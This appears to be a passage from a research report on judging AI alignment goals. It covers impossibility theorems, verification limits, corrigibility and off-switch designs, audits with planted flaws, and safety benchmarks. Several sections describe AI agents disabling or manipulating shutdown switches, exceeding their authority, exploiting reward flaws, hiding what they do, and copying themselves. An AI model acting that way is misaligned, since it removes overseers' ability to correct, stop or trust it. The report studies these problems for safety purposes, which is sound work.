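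The reader who wanted secure laboratories also objected that current methods, which produce language models, offer no obvious way to aim at goals like CEV. Cederborg answered that other methods may come along, and that even if designers are bound to fail, it is fair to tell them that success would be a disaster. That is true, but it doesn't show that CEV should have priority over goals that companies already pursue. Another reader expected practical goals to develop from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec. If so, those documents deserve the same analysis.

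Someone can criticise a proposed goal for a powerful AI without knowing what a good one would be, as Cederborg did when he found the flaw in PCEV. He did think he had to show that some design avoids this flaw, since otherwise the flaw would be no reason to prefer anything else. His modified rule only had to avoid the flaw, and it could be a bad goal for other reasons.

Finding flaws has limits too. After people repair one flaw, they still don't know whether another remains, and rejecting goals is not enough to determine which one a developer should adopt.

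### When getting closer makes things worse

Even if full success would be good, partial success may not be. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy that must meet several conditions to reach an ideal state. They showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one condition, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option. An economy that meets more of the conditions is also not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

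A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Suppose the best output for a chemical, counting the harm from pollution, is 200 tonnes a month. A monopolist limits output to keep the price high and makes 400 tonnes, while competing firms would make 800. Competition is one of the conditions for an ideal economy, but if the government can't limit pollution, breaking up the monopoly makes matters worse.

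According to the theory, partial progress may not help when the conditions affect one another, but this does not imply that it is usually harmful. The authorised-scope goal, that agents exceed their authority in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks, shows how progress could fail to help.

Suppose a bank's agents carry out a million tasks a month and commit violations in 1 of 500, or 2,000 in total. Because the bank knows its agents are unreliable, it employs reviewers, who catch 95% of the violations and miss 100. The developer then improves the agents until they commit violations in only 1 of 5,000 tasks. The bank decides it no longer needs reviewers, so all 200 violations go uncaught, twice as many as before, even though the agents are ten times as reliable. If the developer's goal is 1 violation in 10,000 tasks, meeting it without reviewers would still leave 100 uncaught violations a month, as many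 as at the start.

The bank could avoid this by keeping its reviewers. But to know whether partial success would be good, a developer has to predict what its customers will do, which it can't learn from testing the agents alone.

Partial success could be far more dangerous with powerful AI. Cederborg and Chi describe a method of keeping AI corrigible that works on a limited system but fails on a sovereign one. Success with the limited system might encourage people to risk launching a sovereign one, which they might not have done without the method.

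PCEV can be seen as a near miss. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the designers learn what every person wants, represent everyone perfectly and build an AI that does what the parliament decides, and their only mistake is the bargaining rule. If they had failed completely, the AI might have killed everyone, which Cederborg considers much better than what the fanatics could obtain.

### When every system is aligned but the result is harmful

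Most alignment goals describe how one system relates to the people it serves. Every system can meet such a goal while the systems together do harm, a possibility Großmann raises in a 2026 paper.

Suppose 100 companies each have an agent, and each agent can take an action that earns its own company $10 and costs each of the other 99 companies $1, such as sending automated requests that slow down a service they all use. Every company authorises the action, because it is $10 better off whatever the others do. When all the agents act, each company gains $10 and loses $99, leaving it $89 worse off. No agent has exceeded its authority, and reviewers who examined the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

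People cause this problem without AI, as when fishing crews empty a lake. Agents could make it worse by acting faster and in larger numbers than people can. They could also help, for example by negotiating a limit on requests that all the companies prefer. The outcome depends on the rules for how agents deal with each other, which the authorised-scope goal does not mention. A developer that expects customers to run many agents in the same market therefore needs a second goal that covers the agents' combined effects.

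### Desirable, viable and achievable

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright faced a similar problem when he studied alternatives to existing economic and political institutions. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he judged proposals by whether they were desirable, viable and achievable. A proposal is desirable if it fits people's moral principles, leaving aside whether it would work. It is viable if, once in place, it would produce the benefits that made people want it, and keep producing them. It is achievable if people could bring it about from where they are now.

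Wright discusses an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Someone might find it desirable because it gives people more freedom. But if so many people stopped working that the government could no longer fund the payments, the policy would not be viable, even if every party had voted for it.

| Wright's test | PCEV | The authorised-scope goal |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | It appeals to many people, because everyone has a delegate | Operators want agents that respect their limits |
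| Viable | It fails if fanatics can extract cruel concessions | It depends on whether operators write sensible permissions and keep checking |
| Achievable | Nobody knows how to build it | It depends on the developer's methods and deadline |

Alignment target analysis is largely a test of viability in Wright's sense. People could reject PCEV without changing their moral principles once they noticed that it could produce something very different from what had made it attractive. In this report's terms, a goal with that flaw is undesirable, because "desirable" covers what would actually happen if someone met the goal.

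Wright thought achievability was the hardest of the three to judge because it depends on future struggles and on conditions nobody can foresee. He also believed that people's ideas about what is possible affect what they achieve, so he saw a reason to study viable alternatives before anyone knew how to reach them. A detailed account of a good alignment goal may attract people who then find a way to meet it, but a goal that only sounds good may attract them too.

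### Who should judge

Any judgment that success would be good depends on who makes it. Cederborg admits that someone who hates all humans would see nothing wrong with PCEV. He therefore takes the view of an ordinary individual with no special influence over the AI and asks whether that person should want the project to go ahead.

The people affected by a commercial product have different interests. The developer wants to sell agents, and the bank wants to save on wages. Account holders would suffer some of the harm if an agent misused its access, and the bank's staff might lose their jobs. The developer and the bank, who know most about the system, also have the most to gain from deciding that it is good.

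A vote can't settle the matter alone, because people must first agree on who may vote and how to count the votes. The cases of the fanatics and the barely caring majority show how much those rules can affect the outcome. Arbital expresses the hope that people can agree on a procedure before they know what it will recommend, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. Gabriel considers a related idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Both ideas make it harder for people to favour themselves, but PCEV also looked fair in advance.

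A more modest approach is to collect objections. The developer can ask people from each affected group to assume that the project succeeds, describe the worst thing it could do to them, and say what would prevent that. The developer should publish the objections with its answers, and someone who does not profit from the product should decide whether the answers are good enough. This would make it harder to overlook the people who stand to lose, although it would not produce agreement on what is best.

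### A procedure for checking the goal

A developer can carry out the whole check on paper, before it has built anything.

1. **Assume full success.** Suppose every agent stays within its operator's authority. A fraudster's agents would do so too, and would carry out the fraud more reliably. The authorised-scope goal does nothing about this, so the developer needs a separate safeguard against harmful instructions. It should also consider what happens when thousands of obedient agents interact.

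2. **Assume partial success.** Choose several levels short of the goal, such as violations in 1 of 500 and 1 of 5,000 tasks, and ask what people would do differently at each. If customers are likely to dismiss their reviewers too early, the developer could make continued review a condition of sale.

3. **Assume that someone else succeeds.** When a member of Orthogonal, a group that works on formal alignment methods, described its research in the discussion of *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg replied that such methods could serve almost any goal. The same is true of methods for keeping agents within their authority. A government that wanted to persecute its critics would have to rely on officials, some of whom might refuse or warn the victims. Agents that never exceed their authority might do neither. The developer should decide before it publishes a method whether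 it would still want the method to exist if such a government had it.

4. **Ask whether people could reverse the result.** The bank could go back to human staff if it kept enough of them and its contract allowed it to leave. The developer can estimate how long that would take and what it would cost. With a sovereign AI that prevents people from changing it, there may be no way back, so the developer would have to find every serious flaw before the launch.

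## Checking whether the goal is possible in principle

A goal may be impossible even if a developer has stated it precisely and decided that achieving it would be good. A mathematical proof of this could save years of work. Several researchers claim to have proved that alignment, or some part of it, is impossible, but their theorems are usually narrower than their papers' titles suggest.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

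An impossibility theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, nobody can do X". Applying one to a real goal means listing the theorem's assumptions, checking which of them hold for that goal, and working out which parts of the goal the theorem does not rule out.

Some goals are impossible by any method. In Lawford-Smith's example, no policy could give every citizen of a country more than the average income. Other theorems rule out only a particular method. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but Archimedes had already found a way to do it with two marks on the ruler. A theorem can also set a minimum amount of work. A computer that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, but this limit isn't a problem in practice.

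The words "in the worst case" matter because if the list is already in order, 999 comparisons are enough to confirm it. Many theorems about alignment also concern the hardest possible case, which may not resemble the system a developer wants to build.

The authorised-scope goal covers ordinary office work and does not require perfection or certainty. So a theorem that nobody can be certain an AI will behave well on every conceivable input does not show that the goal is impossible.

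### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable.

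Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever delete the company archive. For any program P that has no access to the archive, we could write a new program that runs P and, if P stops, deletes the archive. Because the new program deletes the archive only if P stops, the checker would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used essentially this construction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), with harm to humans in place of deletion. They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people, and that perfect containment of a superintelligent AI is therefore impossible.

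A response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge points out a difficulty with this conclusion. The theorem is about every possible program, but developers can choose which programs to write. For example, a developer can easily prove that a program that prints the numbers from one to ten will stop. Developers don't need a checker that works on every program, because they can refuse to run the ones they can't check.

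*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build programs that have a desired property. The method starts with a few components that provably have the property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems with the property, even though no algorithm could pick out every such system among all possible programs.

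Their simplest design is a filter, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A "judge" program checks each of the model's outputs, and the system returns a harmless default in place of any output the judge rejects. For the authorised-scope goal, the judge could compare each action with the operator's written permission and replace any action the permission doesn't cover with a request for approval.

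But somebody has to write the judge, which is easy if it only has to stop an agent from spending more than $500 and much harder if it has to recognise a misleading email. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice. A filter that replaced every action with a request for approval would prevent violations but make the agent useless.

The model must also produce an output for the judge to inspect. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always ends, but an agent runs a model in a loop that may continue indefinitely. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. If the agent's inputs also have a fixed length, someone could in principle test them all, so the question becomes decidable. Testing them all is impractical, though, because an input of 1,000 bits, or about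 125 characters, has roughly 10^301 possible values.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking a system once does not show what it will become if it rewrites itself. He shows that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the next version will still be safe. He argues that a second AI capable enough to supervise the first would need a supervisor too. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and he no longer counts such systems as general.

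The result about every self-modifying system follows from Rice's theorem, but the conclusion goes further than that result. Suppose an agent can rewrite its planning code but not its filter, which runs on a separate machine. Each new version has to pass its actions through the same filter, so nobody needs to predict how the agent will change. The developer would still have to show that the agent can't tamper with the filter or get around it. That may be very hard, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. Gumbau Mezquita discusses protective layers of this kind and thinks they sacrifice some generality, speed or exactness. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a system can give up and still count as general.

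### Can a verifier be sound, complete and fast?

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can have any two of three properties, but not all three. A *sound* verifier never certifies a misaligned system, and a *complete* verifier never rejects an aligned one. A *tractable* verifier has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The claim would matter even for systems that always stop.

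A verifier can easily have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete, but it may take longer than the age of the universe to finish. A verifier that certifies behaviour only on a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. One that approves every system is complete and fast, but useless.

Agarwal gives two arguments against getting all three. The first is about computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a standard type of neural network is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The second argument, about information, is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and another system could give the same answers on all of them but behave differently elsewhere. The philosopher Marcus Arvan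 makes a similar argument about untested conditions.

Agarwal illustrates the argument about information with a system whose input *x* is a number between 0 and 1. The system has one parameter, θ, and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. For example, a system with θ = 0.04 is aligned because it outputs 1 on 96% of inputs, but one with θ = 0.06 is not.

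Now suppose a verifier makes nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time, as does any system with θ below 0.1. A sound verifier can't certify a system that gives these answers, because θ might be 0.06. It therefore has to reject every aligned system. More generally, *n* queries leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine queries, this is 0.05.

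The arithmetic is correct, but the verifier made the wrong queries. It could have queried only 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is less than 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound holds only if someone places the boundary after the verifier chooses its queries, but a real verifier knows what standard it is checking.

A deeper problem with the proof is that Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the argument about information treats it as something that can only query the system. A verifier that could read θ would not need any queries. Developers can read every parameter of their own models, although they can't yet interpret most of what they read. The argument limits what a customer can learn by querying a model from outside, but not every form of verification.

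Despite this criticism, the argument about computation is enough to establish the three-way conflict. It shows that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every network and every property, assuming the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. Agarwal goes too far in claiming the same hardness for any non-trivial alignment property. For example, whether a network answers one particular question correctly is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by running the network once.

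Agarwal also limits the claim for language models. Because these models can take in only a fixed amount of text at a time (their context window) and calculate with finite precision, the undecidability result doesn't apply to them. Only the NP-hardness result remains. It implies that verification can be extremely slow, but doesn't rule it out.

In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast, sound method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a slower method could probably settle the matter for such a tiny network. The network also reached only 95% accuracy, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case a sound method could not have certified the whole region.

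The authorised-scope goal avoids the conflict because it doesn't require strict soundness. It allows a 5% chance of certifying an agent that is slightly too unreliable. Agarwal sensibly recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties they have given up and what the claim still covers.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, propose a similar three-way conflict for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. They claim that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, keep its computation manageable, and withstand attacks and changed conditions. If they are right, the limit applies to one training method held to all three standards. A developer that wants agents to obey written permissions doesn't need the agents to represent humanity's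 values, and it can add other methods, such as a filter.

### What agreement costs

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long people and capable AI agents would need to coordinate under ideal conditions. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives a lower bound on the coordination required.

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until any two of them give nearly the same estimate of the score on each objective, with a difference of at most ε. They need to succeed only with high probability. All of them are perfectly rational and honest, and they have unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case they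 must exchange a number of bits on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Suppose 1,000 agents have to agree on 100 objectives to within 0.01. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.64, so the formula gives 100 × 1,000² × 6.64, or 664 million bits, which is 83 megabytes. With 8 billion people, the same formula gives about 660 gigabytes per person, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these figures indicate only the rough size.

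The number of bits required rises so steeply because everyone has to agree with everyone else. If the AI only had to agree with each person separately, the number would plausibly grow with N instead of N², and it would fall to about 660 bits per person.

The number of possible states can matter more than the number of people. For one broad class of procedures, Nayebi proves that the work needed to reach agreement also grows in proportion to the number of states. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states, so agreement would be infeasible even for two agents in the worst case. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values", and that developers should choose a few objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

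The paper also gives an upper bound on the computation needed to align two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose tolerances. Nayebi calculates that his own procedure would take around 10^(10^13.28) basic operations when the agents must also be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Someone may find a procedure that takes far fewer operations, so the number should not be read as the minimum that alignment requires.

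All of these results treat alignment as agreement about how well the world scores on each objective. That model is reasonable for an AI meant to act on humanity's values, but an office agent can stay within its permissions while disagreeing with its operator about nearly everything else.

### Learning what people want by watching them

A goal such as coherent extrapolated volition requires the AI to find out what people want. It can't assume that they want whatever they choose, because people make mistakes. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what people want. Suppose Ben eats cake every evening. Any of the following could explain it.

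| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | He always does what best achieves his aims |
| To avoid cake | He always does what worst achieves his aims |
| Nothing in particular | He eats cake by reflex, whatever his aims are |
| To stay healthy | He plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |

Each row predicts exactly the same behaviour, so the AI could watch Ben for years without learning which is true. But how it should help him depends on the answer. An AI that believed the first row would buy him more cake, while one that believed the last might offer to keep cake out of the house.

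Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help, because absurd explanations like those in the second and third rows are almost as simple as possible. They also argue that a realistic account of human preferences and weaknesses is probably more complicated than these.

This rules out learning preferences from behaviour by assuming only that simpler explanations are more likely. The AI could still succeed with further assumptions, such as that people who say they regret a choice usually mean it. We make such assumptions about each other all the time. But behaviour can't show whether they are correct, so the designers have to choose them, and a bad choice could make the AI very good at serving the wrong wishes.

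For the authorised-scope goal, the theorem hardly matters. The operator writes the permission down, and when it is unclear, the agent has to ask.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

Theorists have studied corrigibility more closely than most goals, and their results show how a conflict between requirements can lead to better designs.

Soares and colleagues considered an agent with an off switch. If the agent expects a score of 100 for carrying on working and 0 for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the switch. If the designers offer it 150 for shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the switch. If they offer exactly 100, it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to make sure that any systems it builds will obey it. If dismantling the switch saves electricity and raises the expected score to 101,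 the agent will dismantle it.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that the problem isn't limited to this one design. They show that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the switch being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One of these conditions is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

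Suppose an agent writes reports, and a switch determines whether it runs for one day or two. The agent is indifferent between writing 5 reports in one day and 10 reports in two days. If it is useful, it also prefers 11 reports in two days to 10, so to be consistent it must prefer 11 reports in two days to 5 in one. Whenever it could write 11, it therefore has a reason to stop people from setting the switch to one day. Adjusting the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because exact indifference disappears as soon as one option improves slightly.

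Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would still prefer 11 reports in two days to 10, but it would have no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run, and adding a report to either would not change that. It would therefore have no reason to use resources to change how long it runs. Thornley and his collaborators have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. Whether this would work for a highly capable model is still unknown.

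*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) drops a different assumption, that the agent knows its objective. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its user, who knows which. Going ahead regardless is worth 0 on average. Giving the user a chance to switch it off first is worth 5, because the user will prevent the bad outcome, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But the robot has less reason to do so as it becomes more confident about the action's value. If it is sure the action is worth 10, and believes the user hits the switch by mistake 10% of the time, then leaving the switch alone is worth only 9.

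Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the agent's single, unconstrained reward with five objectives in strict order of priority. The agent must defer to humans, keep the off switch available, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then pursue its task. It never sacrifices a higher objective for a lower one, so no amount of useful work could justify disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises these objectives is corrigible in the sense of Soares and colleagues, and also proves an upper limit on how fast the risk of failure can grow if the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly.

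"Provably" applies to an agent that already has these objectives, at least approximately. Developers would still have to train such an agent, and they can't use the proof to check whether they have succeeded. Strict priorities also cause problems when the agent is uncertain. If every action carries a tiny risk to the off switch, the agent may spend all its effort reducing that risk and never get to its task. Nayebi addresses this by making the safety objectives depend only on the agent's next step. For example, waiting for a human's approval always satisfies the requirement to defer. Waiting suits an office agent that has time to wait, but it would suit one that has to stop a cyberattack within seconds much less well.

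The conflicts that Thornley and Soares et al. found rule out certain designs. They are not yet a reason to give up on corrigibility, because each later proposal avoids these conflicts by dropping an assumption that the others kept.

### How much Großmann's argument proves

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses many of these theorems to argue against treating alignment as a problem that someone could solve once and for all. One of the positions he criticizes is MIRI's view that AI development should stop until alignment has been solved.

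He makes three claims. The first is that alignment is not well defined, because human values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Calling a system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly does not solve this problem. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers would probably have been delighted. It would be odd to call that AI misaligned decades later because other people had used transformers to do harm.

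His second claim is that even with a fixed definition, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will stay aligned in all the conditions it may meet. His third is that individually aligned systems can still do harm together, as with the 100 companies whose agents slow down a service they all use.

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim, and Großmann writes that they "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". He also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, so his title is stronger than his argument. Still, he is right that anyone who promises a general guarantee has to account for the worst case. For example, a developer has to do so if it promises that its agents will never exceed their authority, whatever anyone asks of them, but not if it promises at most 1 violation in 10,000 ordinary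 tasks.

Much of his other evidence for the second claim comes from experiments in which models exploited flaws in their reward or learned to hide what they were doing. These are serious problems, but they show only that particular methods fail. Someone may find a better method, so even combined with a theorem about the worst case, these experiments don't prove that alignment is impossible.

Großmann's strongest point against settling for low failure rates is that they still allow many violations at scale. If agents carry out a billion tasks a year, 1 violation in 10,000 tasks means 100,000 violations, and a single one could do great damage if it let an agent copy itself to other machines. This is a good reason to doubt that the authorised-scope goal is strict enough, but not a reason to think it is unachievable.

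He concludes that society should invest now in becoming more resilient to harm from AI, because a solution to alignment may never come. This advice doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem, since it would be equally sensible if a solution were possible but might arrive too late.

### Whether to fund a search for an impossibility proof

If someone could prove that an important alignment goal is impossible, it would be better to find out before companies spend billions of dollars pursuing it. One proposal, modeled on a calculation from the Second World War, is to pay researchers to look for such a proof.

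In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could fuse nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs. For the reaction to spread, the burning air would have to produce energy faster than it lost energy as radiation. The physicists chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. Even so, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

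The physicists were studying a specific mechanism and could compare the energy produced with the energy lost. Nobody has identified a comparable pair of quantities for alignment. Researchers would first have to find something that every aligned system needs and no developer could provide.

The physicists wanted to show that a disaster was impossible so that work on the bomb could continue, whereas a proof that alignment is impossible would be a reason to stop. Failing to find such a proof is only weak evidence that alignment is possible. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a relevant proof exists, and a 10% chance that the researchers would find it if it did. The search then has a 2% chance of success. If it fails, the funder should still think there is about an 18% chance that the proof exists.

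A 2% chance of finding a proof could be worth paying for, since a small team of mathematicians costs very little compared with training a leading AI model. But a proof would be useful only if it changed what people did. A company that wanted to carry on would look for an assumption that its systems don't satisfy, and it would easily find one in most of the theorems proved so far. Before the search begins, the funder should therefore write down a statement whose proof would change its decision. The statement should cover the systems companies are building and the weakest goal the funder would accept. "No algorithm can check every possible AI" fails this test, because it follows from a theorem published in 1953 and hasn't stopped anyone from developing AI.

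Funding a search for a proof that the goal is impossible can also be worthwhile even if no such proof is found, because the search may lead to a better design. Thornley presents his theorems as a guide for people who want to build agents that accept shutdown, since each theorem shows which conditions they can't all keep.

Finally, a calculation covers only the mechanisms its authors thought of. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, largely because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Anyone who plans to act on a proof of impossibility or safety should pay a second team to look for mechanisms the first one missed.

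## Finding out whether success could be recognised

Even when nothing rules out a goal in principle, developers may be unable to tell whether they have met it. No practical test is perfect for every system, but people deciding whether to commit to a goal need only a test good enough for that decision. They can often judge the test before the system exists.

### What a good test requires

A company that sells a blood test for a disease has to know how often the test misses the disease, so it tries the test on blood from people who certainly have it. Testing an AI system has similar requirements:

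1. The people involved agree on what counts as a failure. For the authorised-scope goal, written permissions and outside reviewers serve this purpose.
2. The testers have some cases with known answers, such as a model that someone has deliberately trained to exceed its authority.
3. The testers have used those cases to measure how often they miss a failure.
4. The testers are independent of the builders, who usually gain from a clean result.
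5. The builders have not trained the system on the test, or kept adjusting the system until it passed.

The rate of missed failures is easy to overlook, because a clean result looks the same whether the test is good or useless.

### How many clean runs are enough

A short calculation shows why reviewers need about 30,000 clean runs to confirm the authorised-scope goal. If an agent's true violation rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is

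(1 − p)^n

If the goal allows one failure in 10,000 runs, an agent that just meets it has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 independent runs without a failure. A less reliable agent has a smaller chance. More generally, if reviewers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

An agent can meet the goal and still fail this test. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 in 50,000, five times better than required, has only a 55% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a violation. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing a few violations in a longer test. With 63,000 runs, reviewers could accept up to two violations at the same level of confidence, and the same agent would pass 87% of the time. But the developer has to choose the length in advance. If it keeps extending the test until the agent passes, the 95% confidence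 level no longer holds.

Testing an agent on 30,000 tasks is possible but takes a lot of work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check what the agent did in one task, checking all of them takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every violation. If they notice only 60%, the developer needs 50,000 clean runs instead of 30,000. The runs must also be independent. Suppose the developer writes 300 tasks and makes 100 slight variants of each. If the agent behaves the same way on every variant, the developer learns only as much as it would from 300 runs, which can't rule out a violation rate of 1%.

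When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results from a test that it says checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Even a few runs would show that this is a large improvement. But if there were 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be 3%, which is 300 times the limit in the authorised-scope goal. The tasks were chosen to tempt the model, though, so its rate on ordinary office work may be much lower.

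### What a passed audit is worth

Counting violations works when the test tasks resemble the real ones. If a model might have a hidden flaw that rarely shows, the developer can also commission auditors to search for it. A clean audit is more reassuring when the auditors would have caught a larger share of flawed systems.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its agent meets the goal. Out of 100 such agents, we would expect 30 to meet the goal and 70 to violate it. Auditors who catch 60% of the violators stop 42 and miss 28. If they never fail an agent that meets the goal, 58 agents pass, and 30 of those meet the goal. A pass therefore raises the probability from 0.3 to 30/58, or about 0.52. Auditors who catch only 20% miss 56 violators, so a pass raises the probability to 30/86, or about 0.35.

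| Share of violators that the audit catches | Probability that an agent meets the goal after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.81 |
| 98% | 0.96 |

A second audit may help. If another team also catches 60% of violators, and the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, about 11 violators get past both and the probability rises to 0.73. If the second team uses the same methods and misses the same 28 violators, the probability stays at 0.52 even after two clean audits.

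### Planting flaws to measure an audit

Researchers can measure how many flawed models an audit catches by running it blind. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

Anthropic has tried this. In *Putting up Bumpers*, its researcher Sam Bowman reports that several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. The methods included studying the model's internal features and prompting it to answer as someone other than the usual assistant. But Bowman calls the circumstances of this first major trial "relatively favorable", and one success shows that auditors can find a planted flaw, but not how often they do.

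Measuring the catch rate takes many trials. If auditors find the planted flaw in 6 of 10 models, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. For an agent that started with a 30% chance of meeting the goal, passing the audit could raise that chance to anywhere from 37% to 78%. Some models should have no planted flaw, because otherwise auditors who report a problem every time would get a perfect score.

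Planted flaws may also differ from accidental ones. Training a model to misbehave in a particular way may leave traces that ordinary training would not. An audit's catch rate is therefore better evidence when several teams plant different kinds of flaw by different methods.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Developers often report alignment progress using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A benchmark can be reliable without measuring the property it is named after. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely scores on safety benchmarks track how capable a model is.

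They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to look less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
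|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely reflect general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could train a bigger model, get better scores on these benchmarks and present the result as safety research.

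Even the scoring formula can affect whether success is recognisable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration had a 96% correlation with language models' accuracy, while another had only a 20% correlation.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may believe fewer falsehoods, and a customer who wants true answers may not care why. But the score can mislead a developer who uses it as evidence of something else. For example, a more capable agent will probably misread fewer permissions and so commit fewer accidental violations. That is progress on the authorised-scope goal, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would knowingly exceed its authority to finish a task. The developer could learn more by comparing two equally capable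 agents, only one of which it has trained to stay within its permissions.

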